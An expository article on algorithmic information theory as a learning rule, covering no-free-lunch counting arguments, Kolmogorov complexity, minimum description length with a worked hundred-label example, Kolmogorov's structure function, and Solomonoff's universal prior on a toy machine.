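# Occam's razor as a learning rule: Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Levin complexity

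## What a few examples leave open

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar and philosopher, although the idea is older than he is. Scientists often apply it informally, but building it into a learning machine, or proving anything about it, requires a measure of simplicity that works for any explanation. Algorithmic information theory measures how simple a thing is by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it.

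Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the theory independently. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) dates Solomonoff's work to 1960 and 1964, Kolmogorov's to 1965 and Chaitin's to 1969. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff was interested in induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones), Kolmogorov in information, and Chaitin in randomness. Solomonoff's problem is the one about learning, but Kolmogorov's measure also yields a learning rule, as does a variant by Leonid Levin that takes running time into account.

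The learner has one of two tasks. In sequence prediction, it sees symbols one after another and has to predict the next. In classification, it sees some cases, such as images of handwritten letters, with their correct labels and has to label new ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, define classification using a finite set X of possible cases, a finite set Y of labels, and an unknown function f from X to Y that gives every case its true label. The learner gets the values of f on a training subset of X. Its loss is the fraction of the remaining cases that it labels wrongly.

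Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) show in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification reduces to sequence prediction. One writes the cases and labels alternately, as x1 c1 x2 c2 and so on, adds the new case at the end, and asks for the next symbol. The same method works for regression, where the labels are numerical values. But a sequence predictor is given the right answer after every guess, whereas a classifier gets no more feedback once training is over. This difference matters because, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, a bound on the total number of mistakes over a long sequence does not indicate when the mistakes will occur.

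### Three observations, nineteen possible answers

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough that the possible functions can be counted. The inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Given that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the task is to predict f(0).

The observations allow any of the 19 labels for f(0), though most people will answer 0. Sixteen inputs are unobserved, and each can take any label, so 19^16 functions fit the observations, about 288 quintillion. If f(0) = 0, fifteen inputs remain free, which leaves 19^15 functions, about 15 quintillion. Exactly as many remain if f(0) = 9, and the same holds for every label and every unseen input. In general, with n inputs, k labels and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of those give any chosen label at any chosen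 unseen point. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

Two of the functions that fit are

f1(x) = x

f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

both computed modulo 19, so that only the remainder after division by 19 counts. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, the product vanishes, and f2 agrees with f1. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so f2(0) = 9. Since 19 is prime, the product vanishes nowhere else, and the two functions disagree on all sixteen unseen inputs. If one of them is the truth, a learner that has settled on the other gets every new case wrong.

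Statistical learning theory doesn't break the tie, because f1 and f2 each belong to an equally small set of candidate functions. The size of the set matters because a learner that picks from a small one runs less risk of overfitting, which means doing well on the training cases by luck and badly on fresh ones. f1 belongs to the straight lines a1·x + a0, of which there are 19^2 = 361. f2 is a cubic, and there are 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials up to the cubic, plenty to fit three points by accident. But f2 also belongs to the set of functions x^3 − 4x^2 + a1·x + a0, which has 361 members too.

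The theory requires the learner to fix its candidates before looking at the data, and this second set looks rigged because one finds its leading terms by working backwards from f2, whose formula contains the three observed points. But a learner that happened to fix this set beforehand would have exactly the same guarantee against overfitting as one that fixed the straight lines. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the lines do well and the odd cubics do badly if f1 is the truth, and the reverse if f2 is. A small set protects against overfitting, but the theory doesn't determine which small set contains something close to the truth. "Low degree" also fails as a general standard of simplicity, because low-degree polynomials fit some simple functions very badly, such as the one that rounds x down to the nearest multiple of ten.

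A learner that gives every hypothesis equal weight learns nothing from its examples about inputs it hasn't seen. A prior is the set of weights that a learner puts on hypotheses before it sees any data. The uniform prior looks neutral because it puts equal weight on all 19^19 functions. Three observations eliminate the functions that disagree with them, leaving 19^16 with equal weights. For each possible value of f(0), 19^15 of the remaining functions give that value, so the learner assigns it probability 1/19, the same as before the observations. Lattimore and Hutter state the general theorem that, under a uniform prior, every algorithm has the same expected loss, (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. With nineteen labels, that is 18/19. In their illustration, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is still exactly as likely as a blue one.

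Testing does not solve this problem. Suppose the learner draws a consistent function at random and checks it on two held-back inputs. The function passes with probability 1 in 361. If the learner keeps drawing until one passes, that function is correct on the two test inputs but still random on the other fourteen.

Experience with earlier problems does not teach a learner to prefer simple functions either, even if they have turned out right before. Ebtekar and colleagues argue this by treating the series of problems as one big problem. If each of the 19^19 possible functions has a number, a history of solved problems is itself a function, from "first problem, second problem, ..." to those numbers, and the same count applies to its next value. They add a toy version of evolution in which every creature in an infinite population has a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs wired into it, and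 each day a single input kills all the creatures that get it wrong. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those inputs. But if the original population was uniform over all functions, the survival rate on day four is no better than chance.

Rathmanner and Hutter find the uniform assumption absurd for the real world, which is full of structure, and they are surely right about the world. But they believe in this structure because exploiting it has worked so far, and they acknowledge that this argument is itself inductive, an objection David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. The count still shows that any learner doing better than chance must have an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well, and that the first such bias has to come from somewhere other than data. Not every bias is enough, though,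 and Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that non-uniform priors with certain symmetries also leave all algorithms equally good.

### Two old pieces of advice

Epicurus, born around 341 BC, held that if several theories are consistent with the data, one should keep them all. One of his followers gave the example of a dead body seen from far away. Poison, disease and assault are all possible causes, and without a closer look, an honest observer can only list them.

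Keeping every theory that fits the data is a sound safeguard against discarding the true one. It is incomplete as a method of prediction, because the theories contradict one another and the principle includes no rule for combining them. The natural addition is to weight them all equally, but this brings back the uniform prior. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the problem with a watch that reads one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. All these explanations fit the reading equally well, and someone who gave them equal credence could not use the watch to tell the time.

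Ockham advised against positing a plurality without a good reason, and the usual modern reading is to keep the simplest theory consistent with the observations. That rules out the joking friend. It also seems to settle a second example from Rathmanner and Hutter. A man walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4, although the numbers might follow the primes (counting 1 as a prime) and continue with 5.

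Neither "simplest" nor "consistent" has a definition. A consistent theory might have to reproduce every observation exactly, or it might be allowed to treat some as noise. If only exactness matters, a lookup table that lists the observations always succeeds, but Lattimore and Hutter note that such tables predict poorly. Statisticians have formal versions of "simplest", such as a penalty on complicated polynomials in curve fitting, but each applies to only one kind of problem. f1 looks simpler than f2 because it takes fewer symbols to write in school algebra. A formal razor needs a notation that can express any hypothesis, and a rule that converts a hypothesis's length in that notation into a degree of preference.

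### Programs as descriptions

The notation comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer: a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. In this theory a program is the input on the tape, and a program that makes the machine output x is a description of x. Because each machine's rules form a finite list, one can encode them as a string of bits and number all the machines. A universal machine takes another machine's number and an input, and does what that machine would do with the input. One universal machine can therefore run every program, and everyday programming languages are universal in the same sense. A learner's reference machine is the universal machine it uses to measure program lengths, in effect its choice of programming language.

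An obvious way to turn program lengths into weights is to give a program of length L the weight 2^−L, so that each extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability that L fair coin flips spell out exactly that program. Bédard shows that with unrestricted programs, the total weight can be infinite. If a program of length L prints x and ignores any bits that come after it, every continuation of it is also a program for x. There are 2^n ways to add n bits, and each resulting program has weight 2^−(L+n). Together they contribute 2^−L for every n, so the total is infinite.

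The remedy, which dates from the 1970s, is to allow only self-delimiting programs. Such a program marks its own end, so no valid program is the beginning of another. The machine reads its program from left to right, one bit at a time, and must halt on the last bit without looking beyond it. Programming languages with explicit instructions for beginning and ending a program work this way.

Codes for messages have the same property when they are prefix codes, in which no codeword begins another. Bédard's example encodes four letters as A = 0, B = 10, C = 110 and D = 111. The stream 0111010110 can then only be read as ADABC, and the reader knows each letter as soon as its last bit arrives. The code A = 10, B = 110, C = 1 and D = 0 is not a prefix code, and under it 110 could mean B, CA or CCD.

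Because the codewords of a prefix code are self-delimiting, they satisfy the Kraft inequality, which means that the sum of 2^−length over all of them is at most 1. For the four letters the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The inequality also holds for the set of all self-delimiting programs that halt. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves it by letting each codeword stand for the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with it. The codeword 10 stands for the stretch from 1/2 to 3/4, and in general a codeword of length L stands for a stretch of length 2^−L. If no codeword begins another, no two stretches overlap, so their total length is at most 1. Conversely, given any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can cut stretches of the right sizes off the interval from 0 to 1, longest first, and read off a prefix code.

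It follows that code lengths and probabilities are interchangeable up to rounding, a result that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses as background. Codeword lengths L define weights 2^−L that sum to at most 1, and a probability P defines a codeword length of −log2 P, rounded up to a whole number. Bédard gives the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. The matching codewords have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and four times 6, so reporting the winner takes 2 bits on average, against 3 bits for a code whose codewords all have the same length.

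The uniform prior corresponds to a code in which every word has the same length, a standard example in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. For the 19^19 functions, that length is 81 bits. The learner with no preferences has in effect chosen a language in which every function is equally simple.

A language that distinguishes between data sequences cannot give all of them short descriptions. The same tutorial shows that, under any code, fewer than 2^(m+1) data sequences can have descriptions of m bits or less, so the probability of compressing random data by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. Because short descriptions are scarce, there is some reason to take notice when one fits the data.

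Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always build a code that gives the shortest codewords to the hypotheses the prior makes most probable. Someone who prefers f2 could design a reference machine on which f2 is the shortest program that fits the examples. Program lengths are therefore meaningful only relative to the machine, and the choice of machine needs its own justification.

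Fixing a reference machine still leaves a choice of how to use program lengths. Kolmogorov's measure K is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for the data, and one option is to predict with that program alone. Solomonoff's prior M includes every program that fits the data, as Epicurus advised, and weights each by 2^−length, so the shortest programs count most. Levin's measure Kt adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a short program that runs for a long time can score worse than a longer one that finishes quickly.

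## Kolmogorov complexity and learning by the shortest description

Before 1965, information theory measured the information in a message by comparing it with the other messages that could have arrived in its place. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov (1968) questioned how this could apply to *War and Peace*, since it would require a set of "possible novels" that includes it, or even a probability for each. He proposed instead to measure the information in a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

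His definition starts from a programming method A, a computable function that takes a program p and an object x and returns an object y. The complexity of y relative to x is

K_A(y | x) = the length of the shortest p for which A(p, x) = y,

or infinity if no such p exists. Leaving x empty gives the complexity of y on its own. The relative version suits classification, where the learner gets the cases for free and only has to account for the labels.

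Gregory Chaitin published his independent version in 1966 in *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*, a paper he wrote partly on an undergraduate research grant. (Some surveys date his work to 1969.) He imagines a scientist who watches a closed system and writes down a 1 for each second in which it emits a ray of light and a 0 for each second in which it doesn't. A list of the digits observed so far does not count as a theory. But if a program much shorter than the record can reproduce it, the scientist has found a pattern, and the shorter the program, the stronger the pattern. A theory that is simple in this sense can still be inconvenient to use. Chaitin points out that general relativity is regarded as the prime example of a simple theory, although predictions from it take very long calculations.

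Neither of these first definitions required programs to mark their own end. Chaitin added that requirement in 1975 in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, and K(x) now usually means the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x and halts. *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) states that the old and new measures differ by at most about 2 log K(x) bits (all logarithms here are to base 2). The difference is negligible for many purposes, but Li and Vitanyi call it vital for induction because the weights 2^−K(x) have a finite sum only in the self-delimiting version.

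K is awkward for predicting sequences because it counts only programs that halt, and a program that prints 10,000 symbols and halts makes no prediction about symbol 10,001. Monotone complexity, Km(x), is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, whether or not it halts. A learner can predict with Km by finding that program, letting it run on, and reading the next symbol. The two measures differ even for a string of n ones. A program that prints the string and halts has to contain the number n, which usually takes about log n bits, whereas "print 1 forever" has the same length for every n. Km(x) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant, because a program that prints x and halts also has an output that begins with x.

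### Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant

Both measures depend on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove it with two ordinary programming languages, LISP and Java. Let p be the shortest Java program for x. Someone who has only LISP can write a translator that turns Java programs into LISP, and give it p as input. The translator and p together form a LISP description of x, so

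K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c1,

where c1 is the length of the translator. A translator in the opposite direction, of length c2, gives the same inequality with the languages swapped. The two complexities of x therefore differ by at most the larger of c1 and c2, and this number is the same for every x, however long.

The general proof uses a universal machine U whose input consists of n zeros, a 1, and a program for machine number n, which U then imitates. If machine n has a program of length L for x, then U has one of length L + n + 1. The shortest program for x on U is therefore longer than the shortest on machine n by at most n + 1, a constant that depends only on the machine and not on x.

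The constant limits what one can conclude. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a statement such as "this string has complexity 40" not very meaningful, and take the theory to be about how complexity grows as strings get longer. Kolmogorov guessed that estimates from different "reasonable" methods would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is a small difference for a text as long as a novel. But a few hundred bits would outweigh the data in a small set of examples, so whether the constant is harmless for learning remains an open question.

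### Most strings have no short description

A string's complexity can't exceed its length by much, because a program can always contain the string and print it. The program must also mark where the string ends. For a string of 1,000 bits, it can use ten 1s and a 0 to show that a ten-digit number follows, then the number 1,000 in binary, then the string. This takes 1,021 bits plus a fixed print instruction. In general, the complexity K(x) of an n-bit string x is at most n + 2 log n plus a constant.

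Most strings come close to this limit, because there are few short programs. There are 2^n strings of length n, but at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−k−1) programs shorter than n − k bits, which is less than 2^(n−k). Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^k has K(x) below n − k. Setting k = 0 shows that every length has at least one string with no program shorter than itself. Kolmogorov and Chaitin both proposed defining a random string as one with no program appreciably shorter than itself. This defines randomness for a single string without reference to the process that produced it.

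Many strings lie between the two extremes. If a biased coin shows heads with probability p, a long record of n tosses has complexity close to n·H(p), where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

At p = 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits per toss. A learner can use the bias to shorten the record by about half, and no learner can expect to save more, because the tosses are otherwise random.

### No program computes K

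Berry's paradox is that the phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" itself describes that number in twelve words. In ordinary language, the paradox shows only that "describe" is too vague. When the descriptions are programs, it becomes a proof that K is incomputable.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with K(x) ≥ m. Suppose this second program takes 1,000 bits apart from the number m, and m is 2,000. Writing 2,000 in self-delimiting form takes at most about 22 bits, so the whole program takes at most about 1,022. But it prints a string that has no program shorter than 2,000 bits, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for any fixed part of c bits, because m exceeds c + 2 log m once m is large enough.

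One can still approach K(x) from above. The literal program for x gives a first upper bound. One then runs all programs in parallel, a few more steps each round, and lowers the bound whenever a program shorter than the current best prints x and halts. After a finite time the bound equals K(x), but there is no general way to tell that this has happened. Grünwald and Vitányi quote the statisticians Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover on the situation: "You know, but you do not know you know". The uncertainty remains because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x and halt, or may run forever.

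In practice, people often approximate K(x) by the length of the output from an ordinary compression program such as gzip. Grünwald and Vitányi report that, for many compressors, one can show this approximation to be close for most strings in the set of interest. An exception is the digits of π, which have a very short program that gzip won't find.

### Hypothesis first, exceptions second

If the data contain no errors, the learning rule is to choose the shortest hypothesis that reproduces them. Li and Vitanyi give the example of a machine that accepts strings of one, three, five and nine zeros, and rejects the empty string and strings of two and six zeros. Many finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of internal states) agree with these seven observations. One of them encodes the observations state by state. The smallest accepts any odd number of zeros, which is what most people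 would guess.

Choosing the hypothesis that fits best, and using simplicity only to break ties, fails when the data contain measurement error. If n points lie near a straight line but not on it, this rule selects a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through every point and is most likely useless for predicting the next one. A learner therefore has to trade fit against simplicity, and Li and Vitanyi recall that the mathematician John Kemeny had asked for a single criterion that combined the two.

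A two-part code supplies the criterion, because it measures both in bits. The learner first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with its help, and chooses the H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H).

If a hypothesis H assigns probabilities to the data D, then L(D | H) is −log P(D | H), the code length that matches the probability. The more probable H makes the data, the shorter their description.

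Li and Vitanyi derive the same sum from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. The probability of H after seeing D is proportional to P(D | H) × P(H), where P(H) is the prior. Maximizing this product is the same as minimizing −log P(D | H) − log P(H). If the prior is 2^−L(H), which halves with every extra bit, the second term is L(H), and the hypothesis with the shortest total description is the most probable one.

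Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed a two-part message of this kind in 1968. Their approach, now called minimum message length, uses an explicit Bayesian prior. Ten years later, Jorma Rissanen published his minimum description length (MDL) principle, taking Kolmogorov complexity as an informal starting point. The two approaches differ more in philosophy than in calculation. Grünwald and Vitányi stress that in MDL a probability distribution is just a language for expressing regularities in the data at hand, and need not be a true source of the data or anybody's degree of belief.

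Ideally L(H) would be K(H), but K is incomputable. Practical MDL therefore fixes a limited family of hypotheses, such as polynomials with random errors, and a code for that family that makes the search feasible.

### A hundred labels

Suppose a learner has 100 cases, 90 labeled "yes" and 10 labeled "no", and has to send the labels to a receiver who already has the cases. It sends a hypothesis, then the number of labels the hypothesis gets wrong, then which ones they are. The number can be anything from 0 to 100, so sending it takes log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. If the hypothesis gets k labels wrong, there are "100 choose k" possible sets of positions for the errors, and specifying the set takes log₂ (100 choose k) bits.

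| Hypothesis | Bits for hypothesis | Exceptions | Bits for their number | Bits for their positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All yes" | 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| A more specific rule | 30 | 2 | 6.7 | 12.3 | 48.9 |
| A table of all labels | 100 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 106.7 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

The rule takes 25 more bits to describe than "all yes" but needs 31.7 fewer bits for exceptions, so its total description is 6.7 bits shorter. In Bayesian terms, the rule is about a hundred times as probable. The table makes no errors, but it has by far the longest total description and contains no information about case 101.

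The two remaining exceptions may be mislabelled cases, or there may be a reason for them that the rule misses. The code treats them as noise for as long as treating them otherwise wouldn't pay. The learner could add a clause to the rule that names the two cases, but that only moves 12.3 bits from the second part of the message to the first, along with a few more bits to say how many cases the clause covers. An amendment shortens the message only if the two cases have something in common that takes fewer than 12.3 bits to express. Until someone finds that, the learner applies the rule as it stands to new cases and expects it to be wrong about 2% of the time. (Dropping the runner-up altogether has a price as well, in weaker guarantees about future errors than a learner gets by weighing many hypotheses.)

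More data can justify a more complicated hypothesis. Suppose the learner has only half the cases, with five exceptions to "all yes" and one to the rule. The totals are now 31.7 bits for "all yes" and 41.3 for the rule, so the learner chooses "all yes". The rule still takes 30 bits to state, but it saves fewer bits because there are fewer exceptions to eliminate. If the 100 labels were coin flips and half of them were "no", the total would be 108.0 bits for "all yes" and 106.7 for the table. Both are longer than the labels themselves, as we would expect from the counting argument.

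The numbers inside a hypothesis also need short descriptions. Rissanen's formula, which Li and Vitanyi reproduce, assigns ½·k·log n bits to a hypothesis's k adjustable numbers when there are n observations. The half arises because n observations typically determine a number only to within about 1/√n, and further digits would describe noise. If the chance of an exception to "all yes" is an adjustable number set to 10%, that number takes 3.3 bits and the labels take 46.9, for a total of 50.2. This is nearly the same as the 50.6 bits needed to count and locate the ten exceptions.

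Counting the bits used to state a parameter also solves a puzzle of Kemeny's. An urn holds one-third white balls, and someone draws with replacement to find the proportion. If they always report the observed fraction, they can get 1/3 only when the number of draws is divisible by three. Say that 334 out of 1,000 draws are white. Describing the draws with 1/3 instead of 0.334 lengthens the second part of the code by less than a hundredth of a bit, and "1/3" is shorter to write, so a two-part code will choose 1/3.

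### Separating the pattern from the accidents

A single shortest program for the 100 labels might be around 49 bits long, but it need not mark where the rule ends and the exceptions begin. A string of 49 coin flips has about the same complexity and contains nothing to learn. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) describes K(x) as entangling meaningful structure with irreducible randomness. This is a problem if the aim is to apply the structure to new cases without the randomness. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of observations of the heavenly bodies, where one would like the laws of gravity in one part of the description and the particular settings in the other.

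Kolmogorov proposed a way of drawing the line in 1973, at a conference in Tallinn. As a model of the data x he took any finite set S of strings that contains x. The complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and halts. Once S is known, a further log |S| bits pick x out of the list. The structure function of x is

h_x(α) = the least log |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

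The parameter α limits the complexity of the model. When α is very small, the best available set may be the set of all strings of the same length as x. This set underfits because it specifies only the length of x. When α is about K(x), the model can be the set whose only member is x, which overfits because it specifies the accidental details of x as well as its regularities. In between, the curve cannot fall much below the line α + h_x(α) = K(x), since a set and the position of x in it together describe x.

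The 100 labels illustrate the shape, if the only models allowed are of the form "this hypothesis, with exactly this many exceptions" and refinements of them. A model of 11.7 bits describes the set of all label sequences with exactly ten noes, and locating the data in that set takes another 44.0 bits. A model of 36.7 bits describes the set of sequences that differ from the 30-bit rule in exactly two places, which leaves 12.3 bits to locate the data. Any further bits in the model only specify where the exceptions are. Each one halves the set and saves exactly one bit in the second part, until at 48.9 bits the set contains only the data. The total therefore stops falling at 36.7 bits, where the model has captured the whole pattern.

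From that point on, all the models tie at 48.9 bits, including the one that encodes every accidental detail of x. (The table in the earlier comparison took 106.7 bits because its code, unlike an unrestricted language, had no shorter way to write down a particular sequence.) Minimising the total therefore doesn't single out one model. Grünwald and Vitányi take the least complex of the tied models as the one that holds the meaningful information in x, and its shortest program is called the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic.

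Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for every budget, the set that minimises the two-part code is one in which x is as typical as possible, meaning that x has as few features as possible that single it out from the other members. This result holds with certainty, whereas statistical guarantees usually hold only with high probability, and it holds even if none of the models is the true source of the data. They also give an example to show why the true source may be the wrong target. If 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up 0, then "a fair coin" is the correct explanation, but a method that recommended it would be a bad one.

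The unrestricted version has a serious problem, however. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, shows that the structure function is flat for every string that carries little information about the halting sequence, the infinite record of which programs halt. When the function is flat, an extremely simple model already brings the total down to its minimum. Most data that anyone will ever collect presumably carry little information about the halting sequence, since it is hard to see how they would come to encode it.

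One such model could be the set of all strings that some program of at most 49 bits prints within a generous time limit. The set has a very short description that doesn't involve the rule, and locating the labels in it takes about 49 bits. The total is as short as before, up to the usual constants, which would hide the effect for a hundred labels but not for long strings. However, the 30-bit rule is now in the part of the description that was supposed to be noise. Epstein concludes that two-part codes need restrictions on the models, like those practical MDL imposes. If that is right, as it seems to be, Kolmogorov's function can separate pattern from accident only after someone has decided what may count as a pattern.

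### Charging too little or too much for a hypothesis

The result also depends on how the two parts are weighted against each other. Suppose the learner in the example counts only a tenth of each hypothesis's proper length. The totals are then 16.7 bits for the table, 21.9 for the rule and 51.1 for "all yes", so the learner picks the table and overfits as badly as possible. If it counts double the proper length, the totals are 60.6 bits for "all yes" and 78.9 for the rule, so it picks "all yes" and underfits, missing a real pattern. The rule wins as long as each hypothesis is counted at between about 0.18 and 1.27 times its proper length, so in this example the choice of the rule tolerates too little weight on length much better than too much.

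A valid code cannot give short codewords to every table. By the Kraft inequality, at most 1,024 of the 2^100 possible tables can have codewords of ten bits. A computed description length is too short when it omits part of the description. If a learner tries 1,000 features of the cases and counts only the bits for a rule about the one that worked, it leaves out the 10 bits needed to identify that feature. In the example, adding 10 bits would be enough to make "all yes" the shortest description again. Designing the language after looking at the labels is a more extreme form of the same mistake.

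When a learner assigns a rule too many bits, the cause is usually an inefficient description language. If the 30-bit rule contained two numerical thresholds and the learner stored each as a standard 64-bit number, the thresholds alone would take 128 bits and the learner would not choose the rule. At Rissanen's rate, they would take 3.3 bits each.

Unlike overfitting, which shows only on new cases, underfitting is already visible in the training cases. An underfitted hypothesis has many exceptions even there, and because they are not random, they can be described more briefly than by listing their positions.

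Li and Vitanyi describe an early attempt to strike this balance in a system for recognising handwriting. The data were 186 drawings by one person, three for each of 62 letters and digits. The system stored a prototype of each character, and its designers had to decide how finely to sample the pen strokes. With very fine sampling, slight slips of the pen caused recognition errors, while very coarse sampling removed the features that distinguish one character from another. The designers measured the length of the model as twice the number of points in all the prototypes, and the length of the errors as the number of points in all the misclassified drawings. They then looked for the sampling interval that minimised the sum of the two.

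The factor of two arises because the prototypes used real-number coordinates, which took up twice as much memory as the whole-number coordinates of the drawings. The storage format thus determined how heavily complexity counted relative to error. This weighting mattered a great deal because the designers tested each version of the system on the same drawings they had used to build it, so the length of the model was their only check on overfitting.

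## Solomonoff's prior and learning by weighing every program

Ray Solomonoff's learning rule keeps every program that fits the data and gives the shorter ones more weight. A learner that keeps only the shortest program ignores a program one bit longer, even if that program also fits the data and predicts something different. Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s, and according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* he discussed induction there with Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was trying to build a formal logic for it. As Solomonoff recounts in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, his theory first appeared in a 1960 report. The theory gave every sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the inputs that make a universal machine print it. The report approximated this probability using the shortest such input, and also gave a more exact formula.

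In a two-part 1964 paper, Solomonoff described four models of induction and argued informally that three of them were equivalent. By his own description, the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the mathematics rigorous in 1970 and 1971. In 1978 Solomonoff used a result of Levin's to prove that the predictions converge to the right ones.

### A program made of coin flips

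Suppose someone feeds the reference machine random bits, each decided by a fair coin. The machine reads its input from left to right, prints its output from left to right, and cannot take back anything it has printed. (Computer scientists call this a monotone machine.) Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. As a formula,

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all minimal programs p for x.

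A program p is minimal for x if it makes the machine print x, possibly followed by more output, and no shorter beginning of p does so. Without the second condition, the sum would also count every continuation of p. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so by the Kraft inequality the sum is at most 1.

A real reference machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with four instructions is enough to show the arithmetic.

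| Instruction | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000... forever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0101... forever | 1/4 |
| 110 | a single 0, then nothing more | 1/8 |
| 111 | a copy of whatever input bits follow | 1/8 |

The sequence 01 has two minimal programs. Program 10 prints 0101... without end, and program 11101 copies out 01. So M(01) = 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32. Similarly, M(00) = 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32. All four instructions contribute to M(0), which is 30/32.

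To predict the next symbol after observing x, a learner with unlimited computing power would proceed as follows.

1. Find all the minimal programs for x and add up their weights. The total is M(x).
2. For each possible next symbol a, do the same for the sequence xa. The total is M(xa).
3. Predict a with probability M(xa)/M(x).
4. When the next symbol arrives, add it to x and start again. Programs that printed a different symbol, or stopped, drop out.

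On the toy machine, after a single 0, the probability of another 0 is 17/30, or 57%, and the probability of a 1 is 9/30, or 30%. The remaining 13% belongs to the instruction that prints nothing more. A second 0 rules out the alternating program and raises the probability of a third 0 to 97%. If the third symbol is a 1, only the copying instruction is left, and from then on the learner gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each. On a universal machine, other programs would also fit these symbols, such as one that prints 001 over and over.

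### Semimeasures and mixtures

In an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x. Under M, they can add up to less, because some programs print x and then nothing more. A function with this property is called a semimeasure. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe M as giving a positive probability to the sequence ending.

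Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the predictions at every step so that they sum to 1 while keeping their ratio. On the toy machine, 57% and 30% become 65% and 35%. Leike and Hutter point out that the rescaled prior is nowhere smaller than M and therefore predicts just as well. Solomonoff also showed in 2008 that the expected total of the missing probability over the whole sequence is at most k·ln 2, where k is the Kolmogorov complexity of the distribution that generated the data.

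M is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approach its value from below. The program runs all possible inputs in parallel and adds 2^−length each time one of them finishes printing x, so the running total never falls. There is no general way to tell how close the estimate is, and the same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which a program can only approach from above.

Both notions come from Levin. His 1971 dissertation, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), considers every process that turns random input bits into output bits, including those that sometimes stop producing output. He proved that the output probabilities of these processes are exactly the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below.

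This leads to a second definition of M. A mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses, and M is the mixture

M(x) = the sum of w(ν)·ν(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν,

where w(ν) is a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. Each ν is a hypothesis about the source of the data. It may be deterministic, like "0101 forever", or random, like "a coin that shows heads 10% of the time", so noisy data need no separate treatment.

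The two definitions agree because we can divide the random input into two parts. The first part spells out the number of some machine, and the rest is random input for that machine. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this as first drawing a universe from a prior and then drawing a history from that universe. The weight of a hypothesis ν is then the chance that coin flips spell out its description, and a standard choice is 2^−K(ν). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) builds the mixture directly, giving each program that defines a semimeasure the weight 2^−length, and notes that the various definitions in the literature share the key properties. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) makes the relationship exact by showing that random programs and mixtures produce the same class of priors.

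### Regret

The guarantees for M all follow from one property, dominance. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

M(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x)

for every sequence x and every hypothesis ν in the mixture. M may give a sequence less probability than the best hypothesis does, but only by a factor that stays the same however long the sequence grows.

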